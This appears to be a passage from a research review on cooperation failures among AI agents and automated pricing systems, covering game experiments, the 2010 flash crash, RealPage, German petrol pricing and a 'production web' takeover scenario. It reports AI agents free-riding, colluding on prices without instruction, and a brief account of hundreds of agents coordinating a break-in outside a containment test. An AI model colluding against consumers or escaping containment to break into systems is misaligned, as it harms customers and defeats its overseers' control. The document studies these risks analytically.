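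*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports that a similar label had no detectable effect on contributions. The researchers placed 236 people in groups of four for a ten-round public goods game. The fourth member was always a simple program, presented as either a human or an AI. Any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens out of 100. Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the program had contributed and couldn't reward or punish anyone in particular. They responded instead to how much the group had given in the previous round.

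People may cooperate more when they don't know they are dealing with AI, so requiring AI to identify itself could reduce cooperation. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and co-workers in which people cooperated more with bots than with human partners, until they learned that they were playing with bots. Zhu and colleagues also hid who was using AI, and they warn that the benefits for other players might vanish if AI use were disclosed. But people who later discover a hidden delegate may feel deceived, and these short games don't measure how that would affect their trust.

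The effect of using an AI also depends on the game's payoffs. In the chip game, a player can gain only through a swap that someone else accepts, so an AI that looks for profitable trades will often help both sides. In the die-roll task, an AI that aims to maximise profit has no partner to satisfy and can report sixes. In the public goods game, advice that is correct for each selfish player makes the whole group poorer. Even in a game that rewards joint gains, an AI can give poor advice, as ChatGPT did in the weakest-link game.

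Atella-Suri and Kube mention two further experiments with similarly contrasting results. Shirado and Christakis found that bots that behaved slightly randomly helped a network of people coordinate when the bots held central positions. Dell'Acqua and co-workers found that automated colleagues could make teams perform worse and lower their members' trust and effort, even though the automated colleagues did their own job better than a person.

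### Older models and small stakes

Many of the models in these experiments are old. Of the four models that Köbis and colleagues tested, GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other three from 2024. Zhu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, because the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than 40 seconds to respond. Dvorak and colleagues published their results with ChatGPT in April 2025. Møller and colleagues don't name their model. The two chatbots in the Bonn advice test are more recent, but both are versions built for speed.

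An experiment's age matters most when the result depends on what the AI does, because newer models might refuse more requests to cheat or be more persuasive in either direction. It matters less when the result depends on what people believe about AI, which Godazgar and colleagues studied without using a model. Those beliefs could become less negative as people get used to AI, but Dvorak and colleagues found that participants who had used ChatGPT before did not react significantly better to it.

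The sums of money were also small. Players in the flood game could earn a bonus of at most $2.50, and a participant who lied as much as possible in the die-roll task gained about 25 cents. Larger sums would increase the temptation, but real businesses are also restrained by contracts, auditors and concern for their reputations. However, Köbis and colleagues cite research in which the die-roll task predicted dishonesty outside the laboratory, namely fare-dodging on public transport and deceptive sales practices.

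The bargaining results may carry over less well. Zhu and colleagues point out that the small, even swaps people prefer could help earn trust. Trust matters little in a nine-turn game between strangers, but it could matter a lot to two firms that expect to trade for ten years. A delegate that gets more from each deal might therefore leave its principal worse off in the long run. People who negotiate for an employer also have to answer for the outcome, which gives them a sensible reason to keep a veto.

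Short experiments can miss slow changes in how people treat each other. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Shirado and co-workers designed to detect such changes. Pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to make way for each other, with automatic braking or steering to help. The researchers tracked who gave way over successive rounds, including after they switched the help off. They found effects on reciprocity that they would have missed by measuring only how well people drove with the help on.

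The groups were also small, with at most five people interacting in any one game. The games can show how a player responds to a selfish adviser or a partner's delegate, but they can't reproduce a failure across many institutions at once, such as a hundred hospitals ordering the wrong drug in the same winter. Møller and colleagues came closest by giving everyone in a group the same kind of assistant, but each failure still affected only the few people in that game.

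## Do AI agents cooperate with one another?

When both sides of a deal use AI agents, the agents negotiate with no person in between. Researchers study this by having language models play games against each other. These experiments cost little and can include hundreds of players, but no one gains or loses anything from the points scored, so the results may not carry over to agents that act for real people or organizations.

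### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, find out what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses permanently.

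If every agent catches 10 tons a month, the lake refills completely each month, and after a year each agent has 120 tons. If every agent tries to catch 12, the stock falls to 80 tons, then to 40, and the lake is empty in the third month, leaving each agent with 32 tons. But an agent that catches 12 while the others catch 10 gains 2 tons, and the lake still starts the next month with 96, so each agent is tempted to take slightly too much.

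Piatti and colleagues also built versions with a shared pasture and a polluted river that follow the same mathematics. Their main measure was the *survival rate*, the share of runs in which the resource lasted 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest rate, at 53.3% (8 of 15 runs). Eight of the 13 models in the main results never made the resource last 12 months, and most of those used it up in about a month.

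Poor foresight seems to explain this better than greed does. When researchers asked models how much to harvest without any group discussion, even the best model chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also lasted longer in the simulation. Discussion also helped, since the stronger models overused the resource by 22% without it.

The researchers then tried a version of the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They reminded each agent that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. With this reminder, the resource lasted four months longer on average. This is a simple form of scope sensitivity, since each agent has to consider what happens when all the others act as it does. But the reminder also included the sustainable amount, so it may have worked partly because the agents didn't have to calculate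 that amount themselves.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran the fishery with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In this version, every agent needs 7 tons a month and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover that. At least one agent survived all 12 months in 72.5% of runs, and nobody starved in 52.5%. Newer models probably manage the lake better, but the comparison is rough because the food requirement adds a way to fail and the 2024 models had also done better with fish than with sheep or pollution. Still, the five agents needed only 35 of the 50 tons the lake could supply each month, so almost half of the groups let someone starve or lost the lake when it could have fed everyone.

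Rehm also let agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The share of runs without starvation rose to 75%, but the increase could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed five agents, laws hardly helped. Agents often proposed expelling a member, but they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the victim. In a controlled vote on one such law, 8% voted yes when the preview named the victim, and 55% did when the expulsion would happen later and the preview showed no name.

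A common treasury worked better. When Rehm gave the group a treasury of 100 units at the start, the share of runs without starvation in the shrinking lake rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. In nearly all of the runs without starvation, the agents shared the money and expelled nobody.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

*Reasoning models* work through a problem in text before they answer, which makes them better at mathematics and programming. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this also makes them cooperate better. Seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pot, which grew by 60% before the group split it equally. With all seven in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it gave. Agents could also choose a group whose members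 could pay to reward or punish one another.

The researchers counted an agent as a free-rider in any round in which it gave 5 tokens or fewer. Four models without special reasoning training, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, never did this. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini did it 69% of the time, and wrote in its explanations that giving nothing maximised its own payoff. But results for reasoning models were already uneven in 2025, as o3-mini never free-rode on its medium setting, where it gave about 11 tokens a round. On its high setting it free-rode 30% of the time, and o1-preview did so 51% of the time, though each of these two figures comes from a single run.

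Results from 2026 make it look less like a general rule. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, each played once. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The others nearly always defected, whether or not they were reasoning models. But the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a model that follows this instruction has to defect, so the result mainly shows that the models understood the game and did as instructed.

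In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play many games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People average about 37% when they play the game once. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time normally and 26.5% with reasoning switched on. Gemini 3 Flash, which nearly always defected in the one-off games of Tewolde and colleagues, cooperated 57% of the time here. Repetition gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate, because the other player can retaliate.

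A player who defects in the last round faces no retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. A delegate like Gemini 3 Pro might be a good business partner only until the contract is about to end. One like Claude Opus 4.6 would be safer to deal with, but its principal would lose money whenever the other side defected at the end.

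*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that three recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, generally responded more strongly to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. The reasoning models also cooperated every time in a "harmony game", where cooperation is best for each player individually, while the non-reasoning models did not fully understand the game. If better reasoning makes a model follow incentives more closely, it should make the model cooperate more when cooperation is in its individual interest and less when free-riding is.

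Some models hardly respond to incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), agents paid into a fund to avert a collective loss, much like the players in the flood game. Most models paid roughly their fair share at every level of risk, even when there was no risk and paying had no benefit. Such an agent looks cooperative in a social dilemma, but it would waste its principal's money in situations where contributing achieves nothing.

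### Contracts, reputations and markets

Tewolde and colleagues also tested ways to give selfish agents a reason to cooperate. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partner each round, with the partner's own record and those of earlier partners | 23% |
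| New partner each round, with only the partner's own record | 32% |
| Same partner each round | 59% |
| Mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contract with payments between players | 80% |

A contract can work like the fine of 3 in the original prisoner's dilemma, except that a player who defects against a cooperator pays it to the cooperator. The agents wrote their own contracts and voted on which to use.

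In theory, all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation, so the weak effect of reputation surprised the researchers. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, which removes much of the reward for good behaviour. This could be a problem for online markets, where strangers rely on ratings.

The gains from contracts were also unequal. On the same scale, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning achieved 114% of the possible gain, more than it would have gained if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o achieved 45%. A principal with a weaker agent might therefore get a poor share of a deal that benefits both sides and never notice.

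Affonso's bargaining games are closer to the two traders with their peaches. In one, two agents each demand a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. Average demands against other models clustered between 32% and 51%, so most pairs should be able to agree. Asking for too little may be the more common problem, since two agents that each demand 40% leave a fifth of the money unclaimed. Models that cooperated often in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less here, so a test of one kind of cooperation is weak evidence about another.

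Besides bargaining, a buyer's agent in a market has to find sellers, compare them and decide whom to believe. It could do harm by accepting the first tolerable offer or trusting a false claim. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market, from search to payment, with agents acting for both customers and businesses. It uses invented customers and firms to measure how much both sides gain and how easily sellers can manipulate the agents.

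### Larger groups

Agents can monitor and respond to one another more easily in a small group than in a large one. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three small recent models to write strategies for three games, with instructions to be either collective (using words such as "altruistic") or selfish. They then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, and who tended to copy users who earned more. The table shows how well the groups did after many rounds of copying, on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

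| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

The payoffs explain part of the difference. In this public goods game, the pot is doubled and shared equally, so an agent gets back half of what it gives in a group of 4 but only 3% in a group of 64. Users also copy attitudes that earn more, which widens the difference. If half the users choose the collective attitude, one in 16 random groups of four consists only of collective agents. These groups earn a lot, so other users copy them. A random group of 64 almost never consists only of collective agents, so users mostly see selfish agents earning more than the collective agents in the same group.

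Willis and colleagues present these results as a warning about risks, not a prediction. Their agents are anonymous and can't communicate, and their users never stay with a product out of habit. The rules also matter, because copying successful models spreads whatever behavior the rules reward. Tewolde and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which more successful models replaced less successful ones. The share of the possible gain that the models achieved fell from 7% to 2% with no arrangement to support cooperation, but rose from 59% to 99% with repeated play. However, those games had only two or three players, and it is much harder to write a contract for 64.

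A large population can also help cooperation, even if large groups do not. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* found that when agents copied only others in their own group, the smallest contributor did best, because all members face the same disaster and whoever contributed least always has the most left. When agents copied from a large population divided into random groups, those who contributed exactly their fair share did best at moderate and high risk.

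### A thousand agents that agree

Agents can also coordinate without any incentive. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a study in *Science Advances* by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. The agents then took turns choosing again after seeing what all the others had chosen. They had no memory of earlier rounds and were neither rewarded for agreeing nor told to agree, yet many groups became unanimous.

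Suppose 52 of 100 agents hold option A. If an agent that sees this picks A 52% of the time, the split drifts at random. If it picks A 55% of the time, the majority tends to grow, and a larger majority attracts the next agent more strongly. The strength of this pull is called the *majority force*, and the equation that describes it also describes how atoms in a magnet line up. Each model has a group size beyond which agreement becomes extremely unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and roughly 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest group tested. These are old models, and the limit generally rose with capability, so newer models may well agree in larger groups.

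Such agreement helps when any shared choice will do, such as which side of the road to drive on. It is harmful if everyone crowds onto the same side road. It can also be harmful when one option is right and the majority chooses another.

Suppose 101 agents have to work out which of two suppliers is honest, and each has private evidence that points to the right one 60% of the time. If they vote separately, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. Now suppose they vote one after another and can see the earlier votes. Once one supplier is two votes ahead, that lead outweighs any single agent's evidence, so every later agent follows the majority. The dishonest supplier gets this lead first about 31% of the time. Economists call this *herding*. It is a cooperation failure because each agent makes the best use of what it can see, but when it follows the majority, its vote doesn't reveal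 its own evidence to later agents.

De Marzo warns that conformity alone can lead a population of individually well-aligned agents to a harmful collective state. His experiment doesn't show how likely this is, because its agents had no evidence of their own to weigh against the group's view. Financial traders do have such evidence, and an agent that relied on it more than human traders do would herd less.

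### From games to deployed agents

Small changes in a prompt can outweigh differences between models. In Rehm's fishery, agents voted for their own removal between 2.5% and 91% of the time, depending on one sentence in the prompt. In the public goods game of Willis and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote strategies that cooperated 68% of the time when it was prompted for a collective attitude and 8% when it was prompted for a selfish one. A deployed agent follows instructions from its developer and its principal, which will usually tell it to serve the principal and leave out everyone else. Experiments with neutral instructions may therefore make agents look more cooperative than they would be in use.

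Models' training data also includes descriptions of these games. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this may be one reason their models did best in it. Affonso gave the options neutral labels, but the payoffs are still easy to recognise. An agent that reserves restaurant tables gets no payoff grid, so it may not notice that it is in a social dilemma. It might then miss the reason to cooperate, or never think of free-riding.

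The players in these games don't act for a real person or organization, which might switch to a more aggressive agent after a bad deal or a more careful one after a lawsuit. Han and colleagues add that models of mixed human and AI populations typically treat artificial agents as independent, even though one company may own many of them and make them act together.

Cooperation also depends on which models interact. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) points out that all five agents in GovSim run on the same model. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found that similar models cooperate more with each other, so agents from rival companies might manage a lake less well than five copies of one model. For the same reason, sellers that all use one model might collude more easily.

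Finally, the results go out of date quickly. Among OpenAI's small models, Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while in Google's Flash line it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations. (Affonso writes that a firm upgrading to GPT-5 Mini would see 33 times as many defections, but these rates imply about twice as many.) Size also matters, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Many of these experiments used small models to save money, so their results may apply more to the cheap agents that handle routine purchases than to the expensive ones a company would trust with a merger.

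## Has anything like this already happened?

Share traders, landlords and petrol stations handed decisions to software long before AI agents went on sale. Their software was narrower than a language model, but it handled real money, unlike the agents in simulated games. We can compare these cases by asking who was harmed, whether anyone misused the system, whether it escaped control, and whether changing one actor would have prevented the harm.

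### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, published that September. The trouble started with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors were nervous about Greek debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the value of standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen 55% since the morning.

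| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts an automated sale of 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini's price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | It falls by another 1.7% in 15 seconds |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini soon starts to recover, but some individual shares keep falling |
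| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The company, which news reports identified as Waddell & Reed, used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule is reasonable if high volume means there are many buyers. But many of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very fast and avoid holding much. After building up about 3,300 contracts, they began to sell, partly to one another. Volume rose, so the company's program sold faster, although few buyers who meant to keep the contracts had arrived.

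A simple model shows when such a loop keeps growing. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading in the next minute, as firms resell it to one another. The program then sells another 0.09*m* contracts. If *m* is 5, each sale triggers 0.45 of a further sale, and the effect dies away. If *m* is more than about 11, each sale triggers more than one, and the selling grows until something stops it. Nobody knows the real value of *m*, but volume had clearly become a poor guide to net buying. In the 15 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

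The fall spread to shares through arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price gaps between markets. They bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares. Many trading firms' systems then paused automatically, as designed, so that people could check whether the prices were real. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but so many paused or cut back that some shares had almost no buyers left. The only remaining offers to buy were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, some as low as a penny. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

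CNNMoney (2010) reported that the plunge briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, a figure that is often repeated. A Bloomberg story in InvestmentNews, *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010), put the loss at $862 billion in 20 minutes, and Aldrich and colleagues write of "hundreds of billions". US shares were worth very roughly $14 trillion at the time, so a fall of 5–6% comes to $700–840 billion. The $1 trillion figure therefore seems to be rounded up generously, unless it includes losses from earlier in the day. Most of the loss was temporary, since the main indices closed about 3% down.

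People who sold while prices were down suffered the lasting harm. Many were small investors with *stop-loss orders*, standing instructions to sell if a share falls to a certain price. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m., so a sale at half price stood and the seller lost money. Such sales were a small part of the market, because over 98% of the shares traded were sold within 10% of their earlier price.

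There was some misuse that day. Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, used *spoofing*, which means placing large orders to move the price and cancelling them before anyone can accept. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his main batch of fake orders made up 20–29% of all E-mini sell orders on offer, and he admitted contributing to the imbalance between sellers and buyers. That admission is weak evidence about cause because it came in a legal settlement. He also cancelled the batch at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall, and Aldrich and colleagues found that sell orders so far above the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They consider it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash, though they can't rule out that some trading programs reacted to his orders.

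No program escaped control either. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three days before. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. People could still switch off their systems, and some did, but those who went back to trading by hand couldn't keep up with almost ten times the usual volume.

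The fund could probably have prevented this crash by selling the way it had in an earlier sale of at least the same size. In that sale, it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell instead of 20 minutes. The numbers for 6 May support this. The official report's summary says that between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts and long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. The fund's program sold about 35,000 in that time, slightly more than the difference between the two.

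Even if the fund had been more careful, the market would have been just as fragile for the next large seller. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the probability of another flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up standing offers to slower traders who care about what a company is worth. The fund triggered the crash, but many firms had made the market fragile, like the steep slope in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche example.

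### RealPage and rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to a lawsuit the US Department of Justice filed in August 2024, landlords gave RealPage information they would normally hide from competitors, such as the rents their tenants actually paid, discounts, lease terms and how many flats were empty or soon would be. RealPage gathered more data through market surveys. The software combined a landlord's own data with data from competing buildings and recommended a rent for each flat, often daily.

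A landlord could accept the software's recommended rent, override it, or turn on a feature that accepted recommendations automatically. With that feature on, the landlord was delegating the decision to the software rather than taking its advice. Former employees told the news organisation ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations, but RealPage has said the share is much lower. One of the software's developers complained to ProPublica that human leasing agents had too much empathy. If so, accepting recommendations automatically removed a restraint on rents.

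When landlords share data through one adviser, the most profitable rent changes. Suppose a landlord lets 100 flats at $2,000 a month. If he alone raises the rent to $2,100, eight tenants leave for the building next door, and his monthly income falls from $200,000 to $193,200. If the building next door also charges $2,100, only two tenants leave, and his income rises to $205,800. A landlord on his own has to guess what his neighbour will do, but a shared adviser knows the neighbour's rents and may also be advising the neighbour.

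National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* quotes the department as saying that RealPage's software also had features to limit rent cuts and that the company hosted meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information.

The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared buildings with and without rent-setting software. Landlords using the software raised rents more in good times and cut them more in bad times, as any landlord with better information might. But the data fitted a model of coordinated pricing better than one in which each landlord seeks only its own profit. The economists estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of a flat. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers built on their work and estimated the increase at $70 a month, with a total of $3.8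 billion for 2023. Nobody can observe what the same flats would have cost without the software, so both figures depend heavily on the economists' models, and the gap between them gives some idea of the uncertainty.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing. Rico (2025) reported that the settlement would stop landlords from using the software to track one another's moves with confidential data. According to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*, it also requires some training data to be at least a year old, keeps automatic acceptance off unless a landlord turns it on, and provides for a monitor to check compliance. Lawsuits by state attorneys general and a class action in Tennessee continued.

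MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval on 18 May 2026, although its summary calls the approval preliminary. Several landlords in the same case have also settled. A judge gave final approval to Greystar's settlement in March, according to Fowler's *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (2026). Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) reports that the judge had issued a final judgment covering LivCor by July. These settlements do not decide whether the recommendations were illegal. Meanwhile, New York passed a law against software that coordinates rents, and California passed a broader one against shared pricing algorithms. Both took effect by January 2026, and RealPage has challenged New York's in court.

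Whatever coordination there was raised rents for tenants, probably including some in buildings without the software, since their landlords had less need to keep rents low when the neighbours charged more. Whether anyone misused the system is less clear. It was ordinary price-fixing through software if landlords signed up because they expected their competitors' rents to rise too, but much closer to the case of the booking assistants in the restaurant town if each landlord only wanted good advice about its own flats. The alleged meetings suggest price-fixing, though a landlord who never attended one could still have contributed to higher rents.

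The software stayed under human control, because any landlord could reject its advice, but one landlord leaving would have made little difference to rents across a city. RealPage could have prevented much of the harm on its own, since it could have stopped pooling confidential data at any time. But a rival could then have offered landlords the product RealPage had given up, as with the company whose delegates filled the courts.

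### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations can see one another's prices without a shared adviser, because since 2013 they have had to report each price change to a central database. The database was meant to help motorists find cheap petrol, but rivals can follow the prices too. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) uses these records and is the source of the figure Hammond and colleagues cite, a 28% rise in margins.

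Stations without a local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting pricing software. Where two stations competed, margins stayed about the same if only one adopted it, but rose by 28% if both did. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without a rival should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that the software changed how rivals competed.

Speed may be part of the explanation. Suppose two stations split sales of 10,000 litres a day equally and earn 10 cents a litre, or €500 a day each. One cuts its price by a cent and takes all the customers until the other matches it. If the other checks prices once a day, the first station earns €900 that day, €400 more than usual. Both then earn 9 cents a litre, or €450 a day, so the first station loses €50 a day compared with before and its gain is gone after eight days. If the other station's software matches the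 cut after five minutes, the gain is only about €1.40 and is gone after 40 minutes. A station with fast software can still profit by undercutting a slower rival, but neither station can do so once both have it.

In Germany, margins rose only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs, whereas speed alone would have raised them at once. This delay makes it more plausible that the programs had to learn. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models, summarises simulations in which even simple learning programs reached high prices without communicating. Such a program keeps a score for each price in each situation and raises the scores of prices that have been profitable. Its scores may come to reflect that undercutting brings a quick reward followed by retaliation. How stable the high prices are depends on timing and on what each program can observe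 about the others.

The main weakness of the German study is that the researchers had no list of stations that used the software. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large those price changes were, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. If at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time, they counted the station as an adopter. Random mistakes in this sorting would usually make the effect look smaller than it was. It would be a bigger problem if something else, such as a new pricing policy at head office, changed how a station set its prices and also raised its margins.

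Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, and those that expect higher margins may be keener to do so. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station adopted. This helps if the brand's decision didn't depend on local conditions, but it doesn't rule out the effects of other changes the brand made at the same time. The evidence for collusion is strong but indirect, since price records can't show whether two rivals bought the same software or what instructions they gave it.

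The harm to each motorist was small. If the usual margin is 8 cents a litre, a rise of 28% adds about 2.2 cents, or €1.10 for a 50-litre tank. Nothing in the study indicates that owners set their software to collude, and they could have switched it off at any time. On the one-actor test, either owner in a town with two stations could apparently have prevented the rise by not adopting the software, but both earned more because they did. Only the motorists had a reason to object, and they had no say in the decision. Across thousands of stations, one owner's refusal would have changed very little.

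### Language models that set prices

Simple learning programs need a very long period of trial and error before they settle on high prices, whereas a language model starts with some information about price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested how this affects competition by having two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds in a simulated market. Each agent received past prices and its own results, and could leave itself notes for the next round. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

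Prices still rose above the competitive level, and small differences in wording affected how far. They rose further when the instructions told the agent not to undermine profitability than when they added that a lower price usually sells more. The agents' notes suggest that fear of a price war helped to keep prices up. A shop owner with no thought of collusion could give either instruction, and an investigator would find no agreement with competitors in the owner's files.

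Sellers can also avoid competing by focusing on different products. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and remembered earlier rounds. The firms divided the market without communicating directly, each concentrating on some of the products. The same paper describes work by Affonso in which a shopping platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. The customers lost money even though the platform and the sellers had no agreement.

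These experiments used invented customers, and Fish and colleagues ran their pricing agents on a model from 2023. In a real market, high prices attract new sellers, and large buyers can bargain. Rivals may also use different models, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines that case. The experiments are good evidence that general-purpose models can learn to keep prices high without being asked to, but they don't show how often this happens in shops.

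### A case with general-purpose AI?

There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case involving general-purpose AI. The trading programs of 2010, RealPage's recommendations and the petrol stations' software all did one narrow job. These cases show that separate decisions by software can combine to harm people even when the software stays under its owners' control. It is less clear how often this happens without wrongdoing, because Sarao broke the law and some landlords may have known what they were joining. Navigation apps may be another narrow example, but the evidence on whether they make traffic worse overall is mixed.

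The AI evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had coordinated a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July, during a test that was supposed to isolate them. But this was chiefly a failure of containment.

The missing case, a cooperation failure involving general-purpose AI, could appear in the same kind of data that Assad and colleagues used. Many Amazon sellers already let software adjust their prices, and some could replace it with a general-purpose model. If prices then rose only where all the close competitors had switched, and nobody had told the models to collude, that would be such a failure. Researchers would first have to find out which sellers had switched.

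## How could cooperation failures become catastrophic?

A cooperation failure becomes a catastrophe if it does enormous damage before anyone can pause it, or if it destroys the means of recovery. Neither happened when US share prices crashed on 6 May 2010. A five-second pause was enough for the futures market to start recovering, because the companies behind the shares still had their factories, staff and customers. Share prices recovered within about half an hour.

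*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three irreversible outcomes: the extinction of all humans, a collapse of civilisation from which survivors never recover, and a permanent loss of people's influence over the future. The last could happen while everyone is alive and well fed. A nuclear war that killed a hundred million people might cause none of these outcomes, though it would plainly be a catastrophe.

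### The production web

Later in Critch and Russell's story about the management assistant, almost every company has automated fully or closed. Some of the automated companies supply raw materials, and others construct buildings, run utilities or move freight. A new kind of factory can make almost anything from materials, electricity and a few 3D printers. Together, these companies can produce everything they need to keep operating. Critch and Russell call this a *production web*. At first it is good for people, since its products are cheap and many who lose their jobs receive enough money to retire.

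The companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, goals their software learned by imitating human business leaders. Auditors can't follow the software's decisions, and even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are doing harm, people depend on them for basic needs and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and even oxygen run short. The possible endings range from decades of hardship after people manage to shut the web down to human extinction.

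| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Management tools help the firms that use them | AI becomes good enough to run much of a business |
| Firms hand over more and more decisions | Keeping people involved costs more in speed and price than it adds in judgement and trust |
| Automated firms trade mainly with one another | Machines can supply everything the web needs, including repairs and energy |
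| Nobody stops the process in time | The change is gradual, and whoever slows down first loses business |
| The web uses up what people need to live | Its goals give human welfare no weight, and neither law nor force can restrain it |

The first two assumptions are fairly modest, since share trading has already developed this way. The last is much stronger, because it requires every remaining safeguard to fail.

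In a 2021 essay, Critch called patterns like this *robust agent-agnostic processes*. A process is agent-agnostic if it runs in much the same way regardless of who fills the roles in it, and robust if it resumes after someone disturbs it. Suppose one company puts people back in charge. Its prices rise, its customers move to automated rivals, and the next company that considers the same step faces as much pressure as before. Changing one actor does little in such cases because the others fill the gap.

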